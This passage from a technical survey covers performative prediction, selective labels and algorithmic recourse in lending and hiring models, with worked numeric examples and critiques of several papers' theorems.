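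Surprisingly, both sides can gain from this reversal. In one of their examples, an operator predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by a limited amount without changing the outcome. Take a single feature with a true weight of 1 and a limit of 2:

| | Operator leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the operator uses | 0.2 | 0.5 |
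| Rise in people's scores | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Operator's loss from gaming | 0.4 | 0.25 |

People who lead hold back because a larger shift would make the operator trust the feature less. With a limit of 1 or lower, it makes no difference who leads. This regression also has no constant term. If it had one, the operator could cancel out a shift that is the same for everyone. A second result, for logistic regression, avoids this weakness because only people with bad outcomes change their features. Both sides again do at least as well when people lead as when the operator does, and in simulations both often did better.

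A lender should be careful about applying this, because Zrnic and colleagues treat the population as making one joint choice. A single loan applicant cannot influence the next model and so has no reason to hold back. Coordinated groups can influence it, and they may use that power against the operator. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who went offline together until the pricing algorithm raised fares. Refitting faster than people adapt also requires outcomes to arrive quickly, but defaults on long loans arrive slowly.

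Even when people adapt immediately, the operator has to decide how much data to collect before each release. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare *greedy* deployment, which releases an updated model after every new record, with *lazy* deployment, which makes many updates between releases. By their convergence rates, reducing the error bound a hundredfold takes about a hundred times as many releases under greedy deployment. Lazy deployment can achieve the same reduction with ten times as many releases, but the number of records collected between releases then has to grow about 160-fold. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when people responded weakly, and lazy deployment when they responded strongly. Lazy deployment also suits banks that must validate every release, because it needs fewer of them.

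Slow responses make it harder for repeated retraining to settle. In Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model, and the condition for convergence tightens to ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. In the one-number example, ε must then be below 0.5 instead of 1. If ε is 0.6 and people respond to the model alone, refits give 1, 1.6, 1.96 and approach 2.5. If the previous average outcome also carries over with a weight of 0.6, the refits give 1, 2.2, 3.64 and never settle.

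An operator can instead wait for people to settle before each refit. With ε at 0.4, it takes about 21 refits to remove 99% of the initial distance when refitting every round, and about 12 when waiting. But several rounds pass between those 12 refits, so waiting can take longer overall.

Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a credit simulation in which one group responded to the current model, another to the previous model and a third to the model before that. Waiting three rounds between refits took fewer refits at the lower response strengths, but refitting every round always took less time. In those cases, accuracy was also high long before the model stopped changing, so a lender could stop refitting early.

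The group with the latest information had an advantage under both schedules. Over the first ten rounds at a medium response strength, it received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group when the lender refitted every round, and 2.09% more when the lender waited. Brown and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either schedule on this measure. They also acknowledge that an operator has no clear way to verify how sensitive people's responses are, or even that the responses follow a fixed pattern.

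### What a refit costs

Each refit also takes money and staff time, which recent work includes in the decision to retrain. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) forecasts performance and weighs the cost of errors against the cost of retraining. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) argues that a fixed calendar can trigger refits too early or too late. Its method keeps an updated "shadow" model alongside the deployed one and uses the gap between them to judge how much predictive value the operator loses by waiting.

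Delay also matters. *When to Retrain* (2026) compares policies that allow only 5, 10 or 20 refits in a simulated stream of 10,000 steps. In the slowest of its main settings, training takes 500 steps and deployment another 20, and the old model stays in use until both finish. The simulated data change at a given point regardless of what the operator does.

When people respond to the model, comparing the expected savings from a refit with its cost can go badly wrong. In the score example, the first refit is expected to cut the error by 18 percentage points, from 20% to 2%. The next four are expected to cut it by 14, 10, 6 and 2 points. Once people have responded, each of the five cuts it by only 2 points. If a refit costs as much as 5 points of error, a lender that relies on the expected savings will approve the first four, and each will cost more than it saves.

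If applicants are slow to learn the new threshold, they keep aiming for 0.50 for a while, and during that time a threshold of 0.52 does have an error of only 2%. The value of a refit therefore depends on how long the lower error lasts. A lender can estimate this from past refits by comparing the error it expected each time with the error it measured one month, six months and a year later.

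## Which labels to retrain on

The refits in the last section used everyone's true outcome. A real lender learns about repayment only from the people it accepted, and only as their loans fall due. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. For everyone else, the lender must do without labels, pay people to judge the cases, or use a model to predict the missing labels. The choice affects which classifier repeated refits produce, even when every change that applicants make is a real improvement.

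### Training on accepted applicants only

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants at each of five scores and accepts those at 0.6 or above. It then fits a straight line to the repayment rates it has observed:

| Score | True repayment rate | Observed? | Rate the line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | no | 70% |
| 0.4 | 40% | no | 75% |
| 0.6 | 80% | yes | 80% |
| 0.8 | 85% | yes | 85% |
| 1.0 | 90% | yes | 90% |

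The line fits the accepted applicants perfectly but predicts very poorly for the rest. If the lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%, it now accepts everyone, and 150 of the 200 new borrowers default.

Those defaults at least appear in the next set of records. If the model instead underrates people with low scores, the lender rejects them and never sees the outcomes that would correct the error. Records of accepted applicants can therefore show that a threshold is too low, but not that it is too high.

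*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the error from this kind of refit has no useful upper limit. In its example, a refit on everyone would give a weight of zero, while a refit on accepted people gives the largest weight allowed, however large that is. Nobody in the example responds to the model, so selection alone causes the error. More data of the same kind also helped little in the paper's lending simulation, where training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds gave almost the same loss as using only the latest round.

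Selection can begin before anyone applies, because the classifier affects who chooses to apply. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models people who apply only if the expected benefit of passing a screening exceeds the cost of applying. In this setting, a lender that accepted every applicant would still know nothing about the people it had discouraged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the extreme case, a feedback loop in which some groups disappear from the training data.

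### When the model labels its own training data

An operator can also treat the current model's decisions as labels. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study what happens when it does this repeatedly. Their example is a college that admits students every year. Each round goes as follows:

1. Applicants know the previous model and change their features if acceptance is worth the cost.
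2. The current model labels N applicants, marking those it accepts as qualified and those it rejects as unqualified.
3. People label K other cases, which the operator draws from the population as it was before anyone responded.
4. The operator adds both batches to all its earlier training data and refits.

Human labels are slow and expensive, so N is much larger than K. All the changes are improvements, as in the compliant case of recourse, so an ideal refit on true labels would not change the classifier.

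Xie and Zhang illustrate the mechanism with a small example. The training set starts with two qualified and two unqualified people. Four applicants then improve enough to be accepted. Only three become qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. People label two more cases, one as qualified and one as unqualified. Seven of the ten training labels are now positive, so the positive share has risen from 50% to 70%. With correct labels, it would have been 60%. The next model learns from these labels and accepts more people, who then receive positive labels.

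A few human labels do little to counter this. Suppose the operator has 4,100 records, half of them positive, and adds N = 2,000 applicants labeled by the model and K = 100 labeled by people. If the model accepts 80% of its applicants and people label half of theirs as qualified, the positive share rises to 59.7%. Without the human labels, it would rise to 59.8%.

### More acceptances, fewer qualified people

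Xie and Zhang track two rates over time. The *acceptance rate* is the share of applicants the model accepts, and the *qualification rate* is the share who are truly qualified after responding. They assume that the chance of being qualified rises with every feature, and that the model can learn the pattern of labels in its training data exactly. Their first theorem is that the expected acceptance rate then rises in every round. They also state that it tends to 100% if K/N is small enough, but their proof covers only the extreme cases, such as having no human labels, and doesn't specify how small K/N must be.

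The first theorem seems to need a different assumption about the model. The model labels everyone above its threshold positive and everyone below it negative, so its labels raise the positive share where it was already above one half and lower it where it was already below. A model that learned this share exactly at every point would keep the same threshold, because the share would still cross one half in the same place. The proof relies on the claim that new labels never lower the positive share, which is false for people who remain below the threshold. Logistic regression, a simpler model, fits one smooth curve to everybody, so many positive labels at the threshold also raise its predictions for people just below. Xie and Zhang used logistic regression in their experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of growing leniency than the theorem is.

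The qualification rate can move the other way. It never falls below its level before anyone responded, because every change is an improvement. But after the first response it falls, or at least does not rise, under two conditions on the people whom the first model rejects:

- People become more common, or at least no less common, towards higher feature values.
- The chance of being qualified rises at a constant or increasing rate.

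As the threshold drops, it moves to a region with fewer people just below it, and each of them has less to gain by reaching it. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people can raise theirs by up to 0.2, and the chance of repaying is the square of the score. A lender starts with a threshold of 0.7, where this chance is about one half, and its refits then lower the threshold:

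| Threshold | Accepted | Qualified | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 35.9% | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 35.1% | 34.9 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 34.3% | 55.7 |
| 0 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7 |

By the end, nobody improves because nobody needs to. Qualification falls only slightly here, because only a minority ever improved. Most of the growing difference comes from the rise in acceptances.

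Xie and Zhang call this difference *classifier bias* and prove in a third theorem that, under the same conditions, it grows from the first response onwards if the human labellers judge people correctly on average or overestimate them. If the labellers underestimate people, the difference shrinks at first, because the model starts out too strict and becomes more lenient. It may then grow again once the model is too lenient.

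Classifier bias is a rough measure, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. In the Gaussian example, the lender accepts 50% of applicants and 50% are qualified, so the bias without recourse is zero, yet 12.4% of its decisions are wrong. A lender that monitors only the two rates could miss these errors.

### What the simulations found

Xie and Zhang ran their main experiments for 15 rounds, with 2,000 labels from the model and 100 from people in each round, so K/N was 0.05. They averaged the results over 100 runs. One experiment used two Gaussian features. Another used a larger population generated from the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 records. This population had 19 features, and the classifier used ten of them. In both experiments, the simulated labellers overestimated one group of applicants and underestimated another, by 10 percentage points in the Gaussian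 data and 6 in the credit data.

In both groups on both datasets, the acceptance rate rose throughout and the qualification rate fell after the first response. Neither dataset meets the theorem's two conditions for falling qualification, so qualification can fall without them. Both trends also appeared when applicants had only a noisy idea of the decision, and when K/N was as high as 0.3. With no human labels, the acceptance rate came close to 100% after a few dozen rounds. Data on credit card approvals, which violate all the assumptions, showed similar trends with more variation between runs.

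When applicants did not respond to the model, the rates were much steadier. When people supplied all the labels, the difference between the two rates stayed roughly constant, at a level set by the labellers' bias. The drift therefore requires both that applicants respond to the model and that the model supplies labels.

Applicants responded strongly in the Gaussian experiment. The cost formula lets them move by about 0.45, close to one standard deviation of a feature. With a threshold in the middle of the distribution, about 31% of applicants would move. Xie and Zhang simulated the responses and the human labels in every experiment, so a lender can't infer from these results how fast its own model would drift.

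### Labelling by predicted probability

Xie and Zhang propose a simple repair, in which the operator labels each applicant as qualified with the probability that the model predicts, whether or not the model accepts them. An applicant with a predicted 60% chance of being qualified is labeled as qualified with probability 0.6. Four applicants who have just reached a threshold of 50% then receive two positive labels on average instead of four.

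Xie and Zhang prove that this keeps the relationship between features and labels the same as in the human-labelled data. In their simulations, the two rates stabilised. But every later model keeps any bias in the human labels, so if labellers overestimate everyone by 10 percentage points, the models will too.

The new labels also contain no information about who is qualified, because the model generates them from what it already predicts. They only update the mix of features, which is adequate when people improve as the method assumes. If people game the classifier instead, the true chance that someone at the threshold is qualified falls, but the model keeps labelling newcomers at the old rate. The human labels can't reveal the gaming either, since they describe people who had not yet responded.

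Drawing the human-labelled cases from people who have already responded would remove that blind spot, but the model would still be too lenient. Xie and Zhang prove that when the operator uses the model's decisions as the other labels, this change leaves the acceptance rate at least as high in every round. People who have improved deserve more positive labels, and these add to the model's excess positive labels.

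### Two groups with biased labels

Suppose two groups have identical features and costs, but the human labellers favour one of them. Xie and Zhang compare three ways of retraining, using a separate classifier for each group:

| Labels for the favoured group | Labels for the other group | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| model's decisions | model's decisions | lasts until the model accepts everyone |
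| drawn by probability | drawn by probability | stays constant |
| drawn by probability | model's decisions | closes, then reopens in the other direction |

In the last case, the operator can stop retraining when the gap in acceptance rates is smallest, which in one simulation was after five rounds. The difference between acceptance and qualification in the disadvantaged group was generally smallest at a different time, so the operator also has to choose which measure to use. Equalising acceptance rates this way is a weak achievement, because it lets one labelling error grow until it cancels another instead of correcting the human labels, which are the cause.

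Another theorem covers an operator that instead equalises acceptance rates at every refit. This lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group, so its members have less reason to improve. If they know the threshold precisely enough, they remain the disadvantaged group under the unadjusted thresholds in the next round. In at least some populations, they would have overtaken the other group without the adjustment.

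Missing outcomes also make such gaps hard to measure. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the accepted members of two groups can have equal repayment rates even when the groups as a whole do not. One common measure, the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts, is always 100% when calculated only from accepted people, so it never shows a gap.

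If a model fills in the missing outcomes, its errors distort each group's estimated qualification rate in proportion to that group's rejection rate. Suppose the lender rejects 60% of one group, and the model underestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 10 percentage points. The lender rejects 20% of another group, and the model overestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 5 points. The first group's estimated qualification rate is then 6 points too low and the second's is 1 point too high, so two equally qualified groups appear to be 7 points apart.

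### Accepting a few rejected applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random share of the people the model rejects. In the five-score example, a lender that approves 10% of the 200 rejected applicants makes 20 extra loans, and on average 15 of them default. The lender loses money on these defaults to find out that its line is wrong below 0.6, and the defaults damage the borrowers' credit records.

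The lender then has to weight each new record by the number of applicants it represents, a method called *inverse probability weighting*. A borrower whom the lender accepted with a probability of 10% counts ten times. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off when there are only a few loans. With ten loans at a score of 0.4, the standard error of the repayment rate is about 15 percentage points, and with 200 loans it is about 3.5.

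Weighting can't replace the random loans. Under a strict threshold, nobody below it gets a loan, so there are no outcomes from that group to weight. Valdrighi and colleagues tried a *doubly robust* method, which starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with weighted outcomes. It diverged in their lending simulation, probably because the decisions used a threshold.

Outcomes recorded under past models can supply some of the missing labels, because people whom today's model rejects may resemble people whom an earlier one accepted. In their work on fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues compute weights from the whole sequence of past decision rules, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. They assume that the chance of repaying, given a person's features, never changes. Gaming breaks this assumption, so a lender that has found gaming should not reuse outcomes from before the gaming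 began.

### Planning for the worst case

A lender that can't make enough random loans can still put limits on the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that uses true labels for accepted applicants and a range for each rejected one. It assumes that the chance of repaying changes by at most L per unit of distance between applicants. If accepted applicants repay 60% of the time and L is 0.15, a rejected applicant one unit away must have a 45% to 75% chance of repaying. The method then refits the classifier to minimise the loss under nearly the worst combination of values in these ranges.

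If refits with full labels would converge to a stable model, this method stays within κ/(1 − η) of that model, where κ is the largest error in a single refit and η is the factor εβ/γ from the convergence theorem. The final error is at most 2κ when η is 0.5, but it could reach 10κ when η is 0.9. Missing labels therefore add the most error when refits converge slowly.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method over 400 refits, each with 100,000 simulated applicants whose credit scores changed in response to the model. Its loss closely matched that of refits with full labels, and it came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. In settings with stronger responses, a method that repeatedly fills in missing labels from its own predictions also matched the full-label loss, but it ended further from the stable model.

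The weak point is L, which a lender can't learn from accepted people alone. An expert can supply a cautious value, or the lender can estimate one by accepting some applicants at random. With 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, the estimate was 0.287, almost twice the true value of 0.15. The overestimate widened the ranges and moved the result further from the stable model (a distance of 0.363 instead of 0.212), but raised the loss by only 0.001.

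### When accepted people have gamed

The outcomes a lender sees may come from people whose features are misleading. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, study gaming together with selective labels, where a lender learns whether someone repays only by lending to them. They prove that if a constant share of people game their features, ordinary regression on the altered features gives the wrong weights no matter how much data there is.

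Their solution is to offset the gaming with a stricter threshold, such as 0.7 in the score example, and then learn only from people strictly above it. People who raised their scores stop at exactly 0.7, so everyone above it has an unaltered score. The method depends on people stopping at the threshold, although a variant lets them overshoot by a limited amount.

The drawback is that the lender discards a lot of data. Suppose applicants' features are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, and people can move by half its radius. The lender can then use a third of the applicants if there are two features, but only about 6% if there are ten. When there are many features or few applicants, Harris, Podimata and Wu suggest accepting everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to game the rule, and then choosing a rule and keeping it. This second method has a weaker guarantee over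 the long run. If the number of applicants grows a hundredfold, the guaranteed limit on the total loss from learning grows about tenfold with the first method and 22-fold with the second, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, achieve the tenfold growth even when the labels themselves contain errors.

Rejected people are useful for the same reason. Someone who can't reach the threshold gains nothing by altering their features, so their application is accurate. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) uses this to decide which cases to send to human reviewers. Its algorithm requests labels only for rejected people in a region where a label would be informative. Each halving of the error then takes roughly the same number of extra labels, so a small number of labels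 can reduce the error substantially. The proof assumes evenly spread features, a known cost of gaming and reviewers who are mostly right. Reviewers may be mostly right in hiring, where they can interview a candidate, but they can't observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

### Waiting for loans to mature

Even accepted applicants have no final outcome at first. Suppose 12% of borrowers default at a steady rate over three years. After six months only 2% have defaulted, and a lender that counts all the remaining loans as good records a repayment rate of 98% instead of 88%. Retraining on these labels makes the model too lenient, much as retraining on the model's own labels does.

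Waiting three years gives correct labels, but they describe people who responded to a model from three years ago. The old labels remain valid if applicants improve and the chance of repaying at given features is stable. If applicants game the model, and gaming has become more common since, the labels are out of date when they arrive. The lender can shorten the wait by using an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first six months. It then has to check on mature loans that this sign predicts default equally well for people who changed their features and those who did not.

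## When a refit breaks the advice that people followed

Even when everyone's label is correct, a refit can reject people who followed the lender's advice. If the lender in the score example had advised people to reach 0.5, the first refit would reject all who did so in the gaming version and none in the improvement version. Real advice often falls between these versions. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, the 2025 paper by König and colleagues, examines when advice still works after a refit on data from people who followed it. It finds that advice can fail even if it makes people more likely to be qualified.

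### Three kinds of advice

König and colleagues compare three ways to choose what to recommend to an applicant. Let f be the deployed model, x the applicant's features, c the cost of a change, and τ a target probability that the operator sets, such as 90%.

- A *counterfactual explanation* is the cheapest set of features that the model accepts: minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept.
- *Causal recourse* is the cheapest action a that is likely to lead to acceptance: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(accepted after a | x) ≥ τ.
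- *Improvement-focused causal recourse* is the cheapest action that is likely to make the applicant qualified: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(qualified after a | x) ≥ τ.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed causal recourse because changing one feature often changes others. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to be at least $225,000. According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant needs another $5,000 in the bank or another $25,000 in salary. But if people like this applicant save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

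Side effects can also make a change less useful. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. A counterfactual explanation recommends raising income by 0.5. If the applicant spends half of any extra income, the raise has to be twice as large.

Causal recourse accounts for how features affect each other, but its goal is still to change the model's decision, so it will recommend changing an effect feature if that is the lowest-cost way to get accepted. Avasarala and colleagues' formula for recourse with repeated refits has the same goal, since it maximises the predicted score minus the cost.

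König and colleagues introduced improvement-focused recourse in a 2022 paper. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts a low risk of Covid. Cough drops change the prediction by hiding a symptom, but they don't change the risk itself, as a vaccination does. The method never recommends actions like taking cough drops, because they take effort but cannot affect the outcome. In a simulated hiring task, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the applicant's GitHub profile, such as adding commits, while improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

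Both causal methods come in two versions. The *individualised* version uses the full causal equations to work out what an action would do for the applicant. The *subpopulation* version needs only the causal diagram. It averages over everyone who shares the applicant's features that the action cannot affect, so it may ignore much of what the operator knows about the applicant.

### What the refit averages

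After people act on the advice, the operator has old records and new ones. König and colleagues describe the data for the refit as a mixture:

α × (old records) + (1 − α) × (rejected people after they followed the advice)

The refitted model accepts a combination of features if at least a fixed share of the people with those features, say 50%, are qualified. Advice is *performatively valid* for a set of feature combinations if the refitted model still accepts every combination in the set that the old model accepted, whatever the value of α. The definition assumes an ideal refit with unlimited data.

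To see what validity requires, take a combination of features x that the old model accepts. Let h be the share of qualified people at x in the old data, m the share among followers who arrive at x, and w the followers' share of all records at x. The refitted model then predicts

(1 − w) × h + w × m

This equals h for every w only if m = h, meaning that knowing who acted on advice adds no information. The same condition appeared in the comparison of movers and non-movers, and König and colleagues use it to guarantee validity.

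The guarantee is stronger than an applicant needs. If 80% of the old applicants at x are qualified and 60% of the followers are, a refit lowers the prediction, but never below 60%, so a model with a threshold of 50% still accepts everyone there. The advice is valid even though the model is not performatively stable. At the decision boundary, where h is exactly 50%, any shortfall among followers leads to rejection. Advice that requires the least effort sends people to this boundary.

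### How following advice becomes informative

König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, only two things can make it useful to know that someone followed advice. They find them by tracing the paths in the causal diagram that connect the action to the new outcome:

- action → new effect feature ← new outcome
- action ← old effect feature ← old outcome ← hidden influence → new outcome

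The first path exists when the advice changes an effect feature, such as GitHub activity. An applicant who followed the advice then has a different chance of being qualified than one with equal activity who didn't.

The second path exists when the model or the advice depends on an effect feature, even if the advice never changes one. This happened to the engineers who earned degrees after a rejection. The company had rejected them partly for a lack of GitHub activity, which revealed low autonomy, and a degree does not change that.

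If the decision and the advice use only features that cause the outcome, and the advice changes only those features, neither path exists. If we know that someone followed advice, we can then learn only what values those features used to have. Those old values don't help predict the outcome once we know the current ones, because the outcome depends on the current values and on hidden influences unrelated to the old ones.

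The second path is harder to remove than the first. A company can stop recommending GitHub activity without changing its classifier. To stop activity from influencing who gets advice, it would have to drop the feature from the classifier as well, which could make its decisions much less accurate.

### A degree that helps and still fails

In the example of the engineers, half of the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and other people if it is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, whereas people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. For 1,000 applicants, this gives:

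| Features | Applicants | Qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no degree, not active | 275 | 0 | reject |
| no degree, active | 225 | 225 | accept |
| degree, active | 500 | 275 (55%) | accept |

The 275 rejected applicants all have an autonomy of at most 0.55. If they earn a degree, those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. That is 50 of the 275, or 18%. The degree also makes all of them active on GitHub, so their features match those of the original graduates. The refit has to give both groups the same prediction:

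| Followers who reapply | Share of all records | Qualified among people with a degree and activity | Decision after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 275 of 500 (55%) | accept |
| 50 | 5% | 284 of 550 (52%) | accept |
| 79 | 7% | 289 of 579 (just under 50%) | reject |
| 250 | 20% | 320 of 750 (43%) | reject |

König and colleagues report about 48% for the case with 20% new data, because they weight the rates of 55% and 18% by 80 to 20. But only half of the old records have these features, while all of the new ones do, so the rate is 43% by their own definition of the mixture. The decision is the same either way, but with the correct weighting, the refitted model starts rejecting graduates once just 79 followers reapply, fewer than three in ten of the people the company rejected.

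The advice was about a real cause, and 50 people could become qualified by following it. But with the refitted model, the company accepts only people without a degree. It rejects everyone who followed the advice, including the qualified ones, as well as the 500 original graduates, who did nothing differently.

Whether improvement-focused recourse would have recommended the degree depends on the version. Suppose the target τ is 50%. The individualised version uses the fact that a rejected applicant must have low autonomy. It calculates an 18% chance of success, so it doesn't recommend the degree. The subpopulation version can't use GitHub activity, which a degree affects, so it averages over all applicants. It calculates that 55% would be qualified if everyone had a degree, and therefore recommends one.

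The same weakness appeared in the 2022 simulations. People who followed the subpopulation version became qualified less often than the target rate, because the averages could include people the model had already accepted.

Here, the individualised version would have prevented the failure. All followers end up with the same features, so if each had at least a 50% chance of being qualified, their average chance could not fall below 50%. But it could not have recommended anything to the 275 rejected applicants for whom a degree is the only way to improve.

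### Advice that changes only an effect

To isolate the other path, König and colleagues describe a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. The staff know the patient's general score C, where higher means safer, and give a quick examination with score E, which is meant to capture the patient's mood that day. How safe the patient is that day, Y, and the examination score follow these equations:

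Y = C + U and E = Y + V

U and V are hidden influences such as the weather and the choice of questions. C, U and V each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the patient is safe enough if Y is at least 0. The best estimate of Y given both scores is their average, so the model accepts a patient if C + E is at least 0.

Suppose the advice is to give better answers in the examination, just enough to reach the boundary. This has no effect on Y. If the hidden influences are different on the next day, the chance that a follower is safe depends only on the general score:

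| General score | Recommended examination score | Chance of being safe, by the old model | Actual chance for followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| −1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 84% |

The examination now predicts less, so a refit relies more on the general score, and the boundary moves towards C = 0. The new model again rejects followers with a general score below 0, who make up about 80% of the patients the old model rejected. Even a few followers can have this effect, because the advice puts them all exactly on the boundary, where few other records can outweigh theirs.

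If the hidden influences stay the same, the advice works even less well. A follower's outcome is then the same as when the model rejected them, and their chance of being safe is below 50%. This is the defiant case from the analysis of recourse and errors. Followers' average chance of being safe is below 50% wherever they end up, even among those with a good general score.

### When advice about causes is safe

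Advice to change only cause features is valid under either of two nearly opposite assumptions about the hidden influences. Each assumption blocks the path through old effect features in a different way.

**The hidden influences are drawn afresh.** If the hidden influences on the outcome and on the effect features are independent of their earlier values, an old effect feature adds no information about the new outcome once the causes are known. This independence is realistic for the weather, a patient's mood or the questions in a short test. In lending, it might fit a one-off medical bill, but it does not fit autonomy, self-discipline or family wealth, which are much the same when a person reapplies.

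**The hidden influences stay the same, and the features remain equally informative about them.** Suppose an applicant's bill-payment record equals their income plus a combined hidden influence. Someone with an income of 2 and a record of 1 has a hidden influence of −1. If their income rises to 4 and their record to 3, their hidden influence is still −1. The new features show as much about the hidden influence as the old ones did, so knowing that the person followed advice adds nothing. König and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the hidden influences can be combined into a single quantity that can be calculated from the features. Linear models with added noise meet this condition, and so do many models in which the noise multiplies the other terms.

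The degree example violates the second assumption because all graduates are active, so activity no longer distinguishes those with high autonomy from the rest. The same can happen with any effect feature that has a ceiling. A record of "no missed payments" separates careful borrowers from careless ones when their incomes are low, but nearly all borrowers with high incomes may have one.

König and colleagues also state in a corollary that, without additional assumptions, validity "can only be guaranteed for ICR" (improvement-focused recourse). The degree example shows that ICR has no such general guarantee, at least in its subpopulation version. Their proofs support the narrower claim that advice avoiding effect features is valid if one of the two assumptions holds.

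In many real cases, some hidden influences on an outcome stay the same and others change. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student whose ability is fixed but whose sleep and stress vary. The student scored 0 on an exam, needs 1 to pass, and would gain 1 point by attending office hours. If sleep and stress also stayed the same, a student who attended would be certain to pass the second exam. If sleep and stress are drawn again, the chance is 50%. It would be lower still if their distribution shifted so that students were more stressed at the second exam.

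Neither validity theorem covers this mixed case, where advice about a real cause can fail even when everything is linear. We can reuse the equations from the psychiatric example, with C as income, Y as the ability to repay and E as the bill-payment record. U is the applicant's steadiness, which lasts, and V is luck, which changes. An applicant repays if Y is at least 0.

1. An applicant's record is 2 below their income. Steadiness and luck are equally likely explanations, so the best estimate of steadiness is −1.
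2. The lender recommends raising income to 1, which gives an expected Y of 0 and a 50% chance of repaying.
3. The applicant does so and reapplies, and the new record is again 2 below their income. The old model estimates the steadiness at −1 again and accepts.
4. Two poor records are stronger evidence than one. Together, they put the steadiness at −1.33 and the chance of repaying at 28%.

Everyone who reached an income of 1 through this advice had a first record 2 below their income. Followers whose second record is also poor therefore repay only 28% of the time, and the refit model rejects them. It still accepts followers whose new record matches their income, because they repay 72% of the time, which is less than the 92% the old model predicts but well above the threshold.

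### What the simulations found

König and colleagues tested all three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on the college grades of real students. The artificial settings differ in how the features and the noise combine. For the grades, the researchers took a causal diagram from earlier work and fitted linear equations to the data, so the students were real but their responses to advice were not. The table shows how much the refit changed the acceptance rate of followers, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

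| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse, individualised | Causal recourse, subpopulation | Improvement-focused, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

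The theory does not cover all the results for improvement-focused advice, because three of the artificial settings do not meet its condition on recovering the hidden influences. In the cubic setting, the individualised version of the advice did change the relationship between features and outcomes, but in favour of the people who followed it. Their chance of being qualified was on average 21 percentage points higher than that of earlier applicants with the same features.

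König and colleagues conclude that the other two methods cause severe invalidity in every setting, but the setting with nonlinear effects and multiplied noise is an exception. In that setting, people who followed counterfactual explanations were 16 points less likely to be qualified than their features suggested, yet the refit rejected almost none of them. So changing an effect feature doesn't always alter the decision, even though it always alters the data.

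The design makes the contrast sharper than it might be elsewhere. Every setting has one cause feature and one effect feature, and the researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore recommended changing the effect, while improvement-focused recourse recommended changing the cause. If the cause had been easier to change, all three methods might have recommended changing it. In the 2022 paper, causal recourse led to improvement in a setting where every feature was a cause, but only about half of the people who followed it became qualified, because it aimed at the 50% threshold.

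The share of new data was also large. The researchers combined each follower's new record with that person's old record and with one accepted applicant, so the new records made up a third of the data. This is what "α = 1/3" refers to in the experiments, although the paper defines α as the weight of the old data in the mixture. An operator that rejects half of its applicants would reach this share only if every rejected applicant followed the advice and reapplied. If one in ten did, the share would be about 5%.

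Finally, the hidden influences stayed the same in every experiment, so the simulations don't test the mixed case, in which a person's steadiness lasts but their luck changes.

The refit in the 2022 experiments was simpler because it used the original data, which didn't include anyone's response to advice. Models with similar accuracy can use different features, so a new model may reject someone the old one would have accepted. The refitted models often rejected people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but they accepted people who had followed improvement-focused advice nearly as often as the original model did.

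### What it takes to advise only on causes

In a 2022 paper, König and colleagues recommend that operators give only advice that can make applicants more qualified. They argue that an operator that promises to honour any other advice commits itself to wrong decisions, but that without such a promise, applicants may put in effort for nothing.

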